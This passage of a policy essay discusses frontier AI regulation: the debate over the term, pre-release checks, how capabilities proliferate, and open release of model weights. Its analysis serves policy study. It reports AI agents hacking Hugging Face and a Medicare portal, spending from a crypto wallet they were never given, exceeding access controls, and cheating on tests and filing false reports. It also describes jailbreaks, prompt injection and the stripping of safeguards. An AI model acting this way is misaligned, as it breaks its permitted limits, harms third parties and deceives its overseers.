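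Some critics also suspected that companies liked the term because it would keep their current products out of regulation. The Forum's first definition supported this suspicion, because it covered only models that exceeded every existing model and so excluded any already on sale. That doesn't prove a motive, and the Forum has since changed the definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes the newer one, which covers general-purpose models that outperform all those that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The latest commercial models can meet that test.

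Anderljung and colleagues had written that the risks of current systems should be "urgently addressed" and that frontier regulation would complement this work. This shows that they were not indifferent to present harms, but it could not ensure that a summit would discuss them. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defended thinking ahead more generally, and argued for limiting speculation to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society.

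The word "hypothetical" is now the weakest part of the complaint, because in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a test, as Wakefield recounts. The point about limited attention is as strong as it was in 2023.

### A label that moves

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, dismissed "frontier model" in July 2023 as an "undefinable moving-target term". If "frontier" means the best current models, a dangerous model can drop out of the category when better ones appear, and a smaller dangerous model that never led the field may never enter it. The 2023 forum post adds that models behind the frontier will presumably be available to a larger and more varied set of people. The label also flatters companies, which earn it by beating competitors on benchmarks, so a regulator that uses it helps advertise the firms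 it supervises.

This is a sound objection to the definitions based on capability. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, concedes that any such time limit causes problems. It suggests that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover some of the systems the limit excludes.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the July paper's definition, under which a model would leave the category because society had better defences or understood the risk better, regardless of whether a competitor had overtaken it. The paper also says regulators can be expected to learn which training runs are likely to produce dangerous capabilities, even without state-of-the-art performance. The name was a mistake, because in ordinary English "frontier" means the leading edge. Maas warns that courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their ordinary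 meaning, so a law that used "frontier AI" without defining it might not mean what its drafters intended.

American statutes define "frontier AI" by a fixed amount of compute. Maldonado objects that this legal threshold stays the same as the frontier advances, whereas Strait had objected that what the term covers keeps changing.

### The alternatives

Defenders of the term reply that a regulator needs some name for a narrow class of models. "Frontier AI" does at least separate a few models from the rest. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) made a similar point about AI in general when it argued that no single thing called "AI" exists, and that good policy has to distinguish, for example, a chatbot that talks to children from an algorithm that sets prices. The table compares the main alternative terms, drawing on the 2023 forum post, Maas's review and the July paper.

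| Term | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Systems that can do a wide range of tasks | Too broad, and EU law gives it a meaning of its own |
| Advanced AI | Highly capable systems, in plain and neutral words | Everyone who uses it has to explain how advanced |
| Foundation model | Models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks | Includes weak models, and "broad" is hard to define |
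| Artificial general intelligence | Usually, systems that match or exceed people at most mental work | Disputed meaning, and to many people it sounds like science fiction |
| Highly capable foundation model | The stronger foundation models | Needs a threshold for "highly capable" |

Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse their category with the one in the EU's AI Act. Pointing out that every alternative has faults only partly defends "frontier AI", because "highly capable foundation model" has the same threshold problem but none of the imagery. Microsoft was using that phrase and variants of it in May 2023, Maas considers it easier for policymakers to understand, and the July definition begins with it. Anderljung and colleagues could have used it as their term and added the danger as a separate condition.

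### What a new name would change

The EU regulates much the same models without using the word "frontier", which allows a rough test of the objections to it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats "frontier model" as approximately equivalent to the EU's "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and to the "dual-use foundation model" of President Biden's order. The EU's term does not evoke pioneers or suggest that anyone is winning a race, so the objection to the imagery does not apply. It also avoids the mismatch between a definition based on danger and a word that suggests novelty.

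Changing the term would not resolve the other objections. Europe still has to decide which models pose a systemic risk, and a dangerous model below its compute threshold can also escape notice. The EU's code of practice concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so anyone who thinks such risks take attention from discrimination or surveillance can object to it just as strongly. Sanders and Schneier worry about corporate power, and their remedies, which include fair employment for data workers and a public alternative to corporate AI, have little to do with terminology. In an essay published by the European University Institute, Shannon Vallor and her co-authors ask who sets the agenda for frontier AI and who controls the means of producing it, and these questions would be just as pressing under another name.

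Maas gives an older example of a rule that had trouble with its threshold rather than its name. In the 1990s, American export controls covered "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade because computers kept getting faster.

Legislators have kept the term "frontier" despite the objections. California's SB 53 of 2025, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives all use it. Maldonado reports that the Illinois law and the House draft match California's language. Some commenters on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) were confused by the overlap between "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence", though others liked the finer distinctions.

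Outside the statutes, the term's meaning is still broadening. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies it to agents and robots built on frontier models, and to leading models in specialised fields, which the July paper deliberately left out. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition and lists "hype" among the ways people understand the term.

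## The deployment safety problem as a reason to regulate before release

Whatever lawmakers call these models, they also have to decide when the rules begin to apply. Anderljung and colleagues wanted them to begin before release, largely because of the deployment safety problem. Their argument is scattered over several parts of the white paper, but it comes to this:

1. Developers cannot fully specify what they want a model to do, or make sure that it does it.
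2. People can get around the safeguards that developers build into a model.
3. Whether an output is harmful often depends on circumstances the developer cannot see.
4. A model may have dangerous capabilities that nobody knows about at the time of release.
5. Some of the resulting harms would be so severe, or the people responsible so hard to reach, that penalties after the event would not be enough.
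6. So someone should check the model before release, and keep checking afterwards.

Steps 1 to 4 show only that accidents and abuse will happen, which is also true of cars. The case for checking models before release rests on step 5. But a developer who cannot foresee how people will use a model, or what it can do, will have trouble checking it.

### Misuse by people and harm by the model itself

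In their shorter summary, Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that an AI system can cause harm even if neither its user nor its developer intends any. This differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and can check who their customers are, but neither measure helps when an honest customer asks for something ordinary and the model does something harmful instead.

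In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, the model deleted users' files and in some cases entire working databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents.

Some cases involve both problems. The white paper describes an email assistant that receives a message containing hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. The assistant may follow them because it can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text that someone else wrote. The attacker is misusing the model but isn't the customer, so checking customers' identities would not help.

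### The cost of preventing misuse

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, a problem Anderljung and colleagues called the misuse-use trade-off. Their main example is copywriting, a skill that a company can use to draft internal messages and a propagandist can use to produce disinformation. Similarly, an artist may alter a photograph with the subject's consent, while a harasser may make the same alteration without it. In both cases the good and bad uses could produce identical output, so a developer could not distinguish them by inspecting the output.

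Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of a million requests for persuasive writing come from propagandists, and that a filter blocks nine of those ten but also wrongly refuses 1% of the other requests. It would refuse about 10,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 1,100 for every propagandist's request it blocks. Refusing that many would be hard to justify if the harm were a misleading leaflet but easy to justify if it were an epidemic, which is a reason to reserve the strictest safeguards for the most severe dangers.

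The premise about context is weaker for models that run on the developer's own servers. A company can't tell why a customer wants a paragraph, but it can see that one account has requested ten thousand versions of it, and it can ask for proof of identity. The white paper recommends identity checks for models with some severe risks. Customers lose some privacy through these checks, and a developer can't carry them out once it has published the model's weights.

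### How well safeguards have held

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, summarised two years of work on more than 30 models in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In every system it tested, the institute found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request at once. But finding them had become much harder. The expert time needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours, between two leading models released six months apart.

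Having to spend several hours will not stop a hostile government, but it may well stop an amateur, and amateurs were a particular concern in the 2023 proposals. The fortyfold figure compares only two models, in one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute found that protection elsewhere varied hugely with the company, the type of request and whether the weights were public. It also cautioned that a model which complies with a harmful request may still give an answer that is wrong or useless to a novice.

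The institute later found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 as well, according to the publication Transformer, so the premise that people can circumvent safeguards has remained true since 2023. But the improvement strengthens the case for testing, because a test before release is useful to a regulator only if safeguards differ in strength. One model can be forty times harder to break than another, and a test can reveal that difference, which customers cannot see.

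### OpenAI's published incidents

The hardest test of the premise about control has come from agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. In the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. These figures come from OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

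In September OpenAI published six cases as its first reports under a new disclosure framework, which Forlini (2026) described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By 16 October its disclosure page listed 19. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October, but most were from May or June, and OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, described several of them:

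- An internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after finding a way past the access controls.
- A model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made a payment from it to complete its task.
- A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed it from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal. It retrieved public and non-public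 data, read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It told the Australian agency on 10 September through an inbox for public tips, where no one noticed the message until the next day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

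Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, rejected the view that the agents in the Hugging Face case were only following instructions too zealously. He told Scientific American that breaking into another firm's systems was clearly among the methods they were not supposed to use. The wallet case also counts against that view. The model's written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". The model broke the relevant rule even though the rule appeared in its reasoning, so fuller instructions might not have helped.

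Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic and Meta reported that models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. In a May 2026 assessment cited by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the evaluation group METR catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it. Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to the newsletter thezvi.

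This strongly supports the claim that developers don't reliably control their models. It is less certain that they couldn't have, because some of the failures were ordinary carelessness. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. It reported only afterwards that it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, which Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American should be standard. It has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

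The incidents are also weaker evidence for the most alarming version of the premise, in which a model deceives its developers to pursue its own goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face case showed no sign of such scheming. The hospital, wallet and Medicare cases were also far less serious than the mass physical harm or global disruption that the white paper meant by severe risk.

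### Whether a check before release would have caught them

A rule that applies only at release would mostly not have prevented these harms, because they happened before release. The Medicare agent was internal, the wallet incident happened during testing, and at least one of the Hugging Face agents was a model that OpenAI had not released.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this possibility. They wrote that companies often use a model internally, or give it to paid testers, well before releasing it to the public, and that it could have a significant impact in that time. They gave this as a reason to consider regulating development as well as release. The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence for regulating development than for a check at the point of release.

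A law that requires more testing will also have to require that the testing be safe, because testing carries its own risks. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own evaluations took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. The institute had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, and introduced real-time monitoring. By 1 October, it could resume most of its work.

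Checks before release can still find the right problem. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulations run before the model's public release, Astra attacked systems it had no permission to touch more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has a section on the institute's alignment tests, but the company released Astra all the same. That may have been reasonable, since the institute had deliberately turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, but the decision was the company's to make. GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar case, because OpenAI had warned of potential risks before the model began deleting people's files. In both cases people knew about a danger in advance, and if anything was missing, it was a rule about how much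 danger is too much.

Sheahan (2026) acknowledged in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, despite extensive testing. This confirms the premise about unknown capabilities, but it also limits what a pre-release check can achieve. Critics are right that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe in the abstract.

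The white paper doesn't really claim that passing an assessment guarantees safety. It treats a capability as dangerous only if the model significantly adds to the harm people could do without it, and it calls for assessors to consider society's defences. Both that baseline and those defences change over time. Even the most lenient category is for models "incredibly unlikely" to pose severe risks. Assessors search for particular grave dangers, and their checks can be worthwhile even if they miss some, but the checks become harmful if officials or customers mistake a pass for a guarantee.

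### Whether liability could do the job

Tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, gives a company a reason to be careful, and the company knows its product better than any official does. Anderljung and colleagues left open how far such liability could complement regulation or even replace it in some contexts.

Liability could help considerably with harm like the deleted databases, because the victims notice at once, they know which product was responsible, and the loss is limited. It works much less well for the severe risks that the 2023 proposals were meant to address. No company could pay for a pandemic, so beyond a certain point the threat of larger damages adds no further deterrence. Fault may also be hard to prove, since the developer of a general-purpose model can often truthfully say that it did not know of the danger.

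The Medicare breach exposed another weakness of liability, which was little discussed in the 2023 debate. The Australian agency learned of the breach from OpenAI nearly three months after it happened, and victims cannot sue over an intrusion they don't know about. If only the developer can discover the harm, heavy liability may even discourage it from looking. Fines after the event have the same weakness unless the law also requires companies to search for incidents and report them.

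### Regulating uses instead of models

Montgomery raised the older objection, that government should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology. The British government argued similarly in its 2023 white paper that AI's risks depend mainly on the context in which people use it. If a copywriter and a propagandist use the same model, it seems sensible to pursue the propagandist rather than regulate the model.

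Anderljung and colleagues replied that rules for particular sectors work when the users are few and easy to identify, as hospitals and banks are. Releasing a general-purpose model with an undetected dangerous capability gives that capability to users nobody can predict. Some of them will be criminals, terrorists or hostile states, who will not follow sector rules. The reply is sound. The Medicare case also shows a danger that a list of high-risk uses would miss, because the task was research into medical spending and the danger came from what the agent did to complete it.

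This reply does not fully answer the version of the objection made by Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the training method behind today's language models. His *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguished between releasing a model, by which he meant handing over its weights and code, and deploying it, which means running it in a system that can affect something. He argued that the law should cover only deployment, because weights are a list of numbers and cannot hurt anyone until somebody deploys them. He also doubted that a developer could answer for a model's later behaviour, since others can retrain it. One group retrained a Chinese model using about 0.03% of the original training time, and it stopped repeating the Communist Party's line on Taiwan and Xinjiang.

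Howard's rule applies across sectors, and he wanted it to cover deployment inside a company as well as outside. He even counted a model still in training as deployed if its developer had connected it to external systems. His proposal would therefore have covered the Medicare agent, which a law triggered by public release would have missed. His proposal and the 2023 proposals differ little on models that stay on a company's servers, since both would put duties on the developer for what the running system does. They still differ on published weights, where the person who deploys the model may be someone no regulator can find.

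## How capabilities spread through release, reproduction and theft

A model's abilities can spread to people no regulator can find in several ways. Its developer can release it openly, a rival company can build an equally good model, a thief can take the weights, and anyone with an account can train a cheaper model to imitate its answers. Proliferation is the third problem that Anderljung and colleagues identified, and it makes the other two worse because a developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release can restrict or withdraw a model that only it holds, but can do nothing about copies.

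### Cheap to run and impossible to recall

The problem starts with the gap between the cost of training a leading model and the much lower cost of running it, which means that far more people can afford to misuse one than to build one. (Training costs for a given capability have fallen since 2023, which adds builders and makes any licence harder to enforce.)

Misuse can be cheap, as prices from 2026 show. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a budget of 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, to attack a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A gang with $100,000 could not train either model, but it could pay for more than 2,000 of the $46 runs. Those runs would probably not have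 completed the attack, since GLM-5.2 stalled on average around step 11 of 32, but its successors will get further at similar prices.

The developer also permanently loses control of published weights. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, but a thief may keep them private, while published weights are available to everyone at once. Anderljung and colleagues added that people may not know how important it was to contain a model until it has spread.

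### The cases of 2023

The white paper illustrated the problem with five cases.

| Original model | What followed | Route | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia), which generates photorealistic faces | Anyone could download and use it | Open release | Immediate |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), which predicts the shapes of proteins | OpenFold, a similarly capable open model | Reproduction | About two years |
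| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind), which did better on many tests | Reproduction | About seven months |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Copies of the weights on several websites | Leak | About a week |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca (Stanford University) | Imitation from outputs | About three months |

These times measure different things. Nvidia released StyleGAN in February 2019, and later that year fake social media accounts were found using its faces as profile pictures. It is the only one of the five for which the paper records a harmful use. Gopher came from DeepMind, one of the few companies rich enough to build such a model. DeepMind announced it in December 2021, a year after its documentation suggests it was developed. The seven months therefore show how quickly a wealthy competitor could catch up, but are little evidence of how quickly criminals could.

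Meta did not release LLaMA's weights openly, but let researchers apply for them. Within a week of the model's announcement, people had posted the weights online in breach of Meta's terms. Sharing weights with many outsiders under a contract can therefore have the same result as publishing them.

The Stanford researchers then built Alpaca for less than $600 by fine-tuning LLaMA on sample answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. That price understates the full cost because it excludes what Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. Alpaca was an attempt to recreate ChatGPT but did not match it. The researchers took Alpaca offline because of its cost and safety concerns, but left the code and instructions online for others to use.

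Anderljung and colleagues warned that their examples were not necessarily typical, and five hand-picked cases cannot show how fast capabilities generally spread. They also noted that some of the examples were benign or beneficial. OpenFold, for example, helped biologists because it needed much less training data than AlphaFold 2 and was faster and easier to run. For models available only through an API, the paper estimated that others commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years, because many leading models used simple algorithms and freely available data.

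### How far behind open-weight models are now

Analysts have since moved from single cases to measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They take the best open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between them. The lag covers both reproduction and release, because another company has to reach the capability and then publish the weights.

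*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability that combines many tests on a scale meant to stay comparable over time. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release varied a good deal among earlier flagship models. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

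In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index restricted to hacking and related skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160, between GPT-5.4, a closed model from March (157), and GPT-5.5, from April (162). By then the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may mean little.

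In AISI's own tests in the summer, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it ran fewer simulations. AISI's figures may slightly overstate the lag because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that the lag has widened again, because Epoch used a different index and measured the lag from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release.

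The measured lag of open models also depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on tests with public ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data and inflate scores. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws, but one such result doesn't show that the lag has vanished.

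The measurements all show that strong open-weight models now follow closed ones within months. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, close to its earlier estimate of three. The white paper's figure of one to two years was therefore too long. These figures understate the lag in one respect, since a laboratory may have had a private model with the same abilities long before it released one.

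### Copying from outputs, and theft

AI companies allege that others now imitate their models on a large scale, as Stanford tried to do on a smaller one with Alpaca. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models on its answers. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such copying is hard to detect. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the company made a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba.

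The accusations grew in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency and other American agencies, and notes that Anthropic separately accused seven laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, which sought Claude's step-by-step reasoning. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that some laboratories also passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own.

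Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and none of these disclosures measures how much the copying contributed to China's models. But the two best open-weight models in the measurements above come from developers Anthropic accuses of copying, Moonshot (which made Kimi K3.1 Pro) and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and copying may explain part of the developers' speed. Anthropic also argues that a copied model is unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. That seems right, since someone copying a model's skill at coding has no reason to copy its refusals.

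There is less evidence of outright theft of weights. None of the white paper's five cases involved a break-in, and the 2026 accusations concern answers rather than weights. Anderljung and colleagues inferred the risk from past cyberattacks, in which both governments and lone criminals got into systems holding comparably valuable files. They expected attempts to steal weights to become more sophisticated as models gained strategic importance. The Hugging Face incident makes such theft more plausible, because the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. A thief can also steal weights before a model is released, so security rules that begin only at release would come too late.

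### When the spread of a capability is dangerous

Most capabilities that spread do no serious harm. Spread is a reason to regulate only if the capability is dangerous, if the copy makes it easier for people to do harm, and if it reaches them before society has adequate defences. The 2023 cases showed that capabilities spread quickly, but not that these conditions were met. StyleGAN comes closest to meeting them. Fraudsters could already use stolen photographs, but a reverse image search may expose those, whereas it will not find the source of a newly generated face. Even so, the harm was far less severe than the risks the paper addressed.

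Hacking in 2026 is a much better test of the argument. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix becomes public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study it to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. It produced working attacks that needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. This capability is plainly dangerous. Skilled hackers could already work backwards from a fix, but the model makes the work cheap and available to people without their skill. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream also found that someone had used open-source AI agents in a real automated attack on Taiwan's government.

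It is less clear whether defences can keep up with such capabilities. Firefox's makers could deliver updates sooner, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair systems before attackers get comparable models without safeguards. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October that strained emergency security teams. He thought the strain suggested that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet, but he expected the repairs to take a long time.

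A few months would help much less in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than fixing a browser. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology as well as hacking, and refused none of the biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses. The lack of refusals is a worrying result about safeguards, but it does not establish that the model would help an amateur make a weapon, as the proliferation argument requires.

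### What a lag of months means for one country's rules

A law in one country can control what its own companies release, but for many capabilities a foreign company will publish something similar a few months later. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that much of their plan fitted the United States most directly. If the United States had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, people who wanted a powerful open-weight model could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better. (Whether governments should restrict open release at all depends on its benefits as well.)

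A purely national rule can shorten the lag between an American model's release and the release of a foreign model that matches it. If American law had required a 60-day check before the release of Claude Fable 5.1, and Moonshot had kept to its own timetable, Kimi's weights would have come out four days after the Claude model they matched, instead of 64. But if Moonshot had depended on copying Claude's public answers, the check would have delayed Kimi too, and the lag would have stayed much the same. What American rules can achieve therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese developers rely on copying, which nobody has measured.

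Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluding that open-weight models had advanced so far that restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model unusually good at hacking, no longer mattered. That was premature in June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October, GLM-5.3 was within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so Uren was nearly right by then. Restricting Mythos had delayed general access to that level of skill by about half a year, which is of little use unless defenders spend the time on repairs.

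A national rule can do more to warn a government about a dangerous capability than to stop the capability from spreading. If a developer has to report the capability when it first finds it, its government learns of it before the closed model is on sale, and probably several months before an open-weight equivalent exists. Keeping the capability from criminals permanently would require the cooperation of every country whose companies can build such a model, which at present means China above all. Some restraint already exists there. In August Z.ai announced that only selected security partners would get access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, but by October Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model for hacking.

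## The dispute over open release of the most capable models

Open release is the fastest and most permanent way for a dangerous capability to spread, but Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that it also has benefits. It makes advanced AI cheaper to use, and it lets academics study larger models than they could afford to train, which helps the public hold AI companies to account. Anderljung and colleagues and their critics agreed that developers should be free to publish most models, but disagreed about the few that might be dangerous.

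### What the white paper asked for

The white paper said that open release "can be an important public good" but proposed an exception for frontier models. It said their potentially dangerous capabilities should perhaps not be released openly "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". The paper compared this to security researchers withholding the details of a software flaw to give the company responsible time to fix it. It also said developers should be able to withdraw a model at short notice, which they cannot do once the weights are public. If an assessment found no severe risk but left real uncertainty, the paper suggested keeping the weights from high-risk parties and monitoring the model for perhaps 12 months.

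The paper's appendix suggested minimal requirements for open models one or two orders of magnitude below the compute threshold, but the paper did not specify what they were. These requirements would conflict with the appendix's exemption for everything below 10^26 FLOP, so a legislator who adopted both would have to exclude open models from the exemption.

The comparison with software flaws only partly works. A security researcher keeps a flaw secret until the company fixes it, but no fix makes a published model permanently safe, because users can fine-tune away its refusals. The paper's approach to risk suggests that a developer could instead wait to publish a model until its capabilities were common elsewhere or society could defend against them. That might take months for hacking and much longer for biological weapons.

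### Howard's case for wide access

Four days after the white paper, Jeremy Howard published the best-known reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). It began as a critical review of the draft, which two of the lead authors had sent him before release. Another of the paper's authors, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen the criticism. The argument runs as follows:

1. A foundation model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm.
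2. The only sure way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model can fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build better models, so they gain far more power than people who have only the service.
4. Anyone who wants that power will spend $100 million or so to train a model, or will steal one through bribery, blackmail or hacking.
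5. The most powerful technology in history would then belong to the rich and the unscrupulous, and differences in power of that size have led to violence and subjugation.
6. Society would be safer if everyone had full access, because most people are not malicious and far more experts could look for threats and respond to them.

Howard's first step is correct, but the white paper didn't ask for a guarantee of safety, and his second step applies only to models that testers have found dangerous or cannot clear. Howard deliberately focused his argument on extremely powerful AI because he thought the proposals would be a tolerable mistake if progress levelled off. But a technology so powerful that excluding people from it is intolerable could probably also do enormous damage if misused. He compared access to AI with access to education and the vote. That comparison holds only if a malicious person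 with a powerful model can do only limited harm, and the white paper was about models that might enable much greater harm.

The third step is the strongest. Howard was not quite fair to accuse the white paper of ignoring this difference in power. The paper listed centralisation of power among the possible side effects of licensing, and recommended action against abuses of market dominance and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. But it did not discuss what happens when a few companies can use a model without restrictions and everyone else gets a filtered version.

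Howard's fourth and fifth steps are in tension with his argument that limits on training are unenforceable. Volunteers could train a model together over the internet, he wrote, perhaps on computers built for games, and only surveillance of every computer could stop them. If that is true, capable open models will keep appearing even if the law forbids them, and power will not become as concentrated as he feared. He could answer that law-abiding people would obey the restrictions while criminals and governments would not. This harm would grow the longer the restrictions lasted, so it counts more against a permanent ban than against a delay of a few months.

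Whether wide access makes society safer is an empirical question, and Howard's evidence came mainly from software. Open-source programs such as Linux run much of the internet, and outsiders can find and fix their faults. Howard also proposed protecting sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA, and requiring disclosure from anyone who connects AI to it. Both measures would be useful whether or not governments restricted open release.

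### Two replies from the autumn of 2023

In September, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), including Anderljung, Korinek and Schuett from the white paper, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They agreed that publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, but expected the balance for open models to shift towards attackers as the models improved. An attacker can remove a model's safeguards and train it in new harmful skills. Researchers need a lot of time and money to find a model's faults, and often have no straightforward way to fix them. Even when a developer publishes a better version, nobody can make users adopt it, and criminals have good reason to keep the old one.

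"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" concluded that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, "at least not initially", though publication might become safe as society grew more resilient. In the meantime, companies could give researchers and auditors special access, release models in stages, and give the public more say in how they govern AI. The paper conceded that these alternatives also have shortcomings. One problem is that companies could refuse access to their critics.

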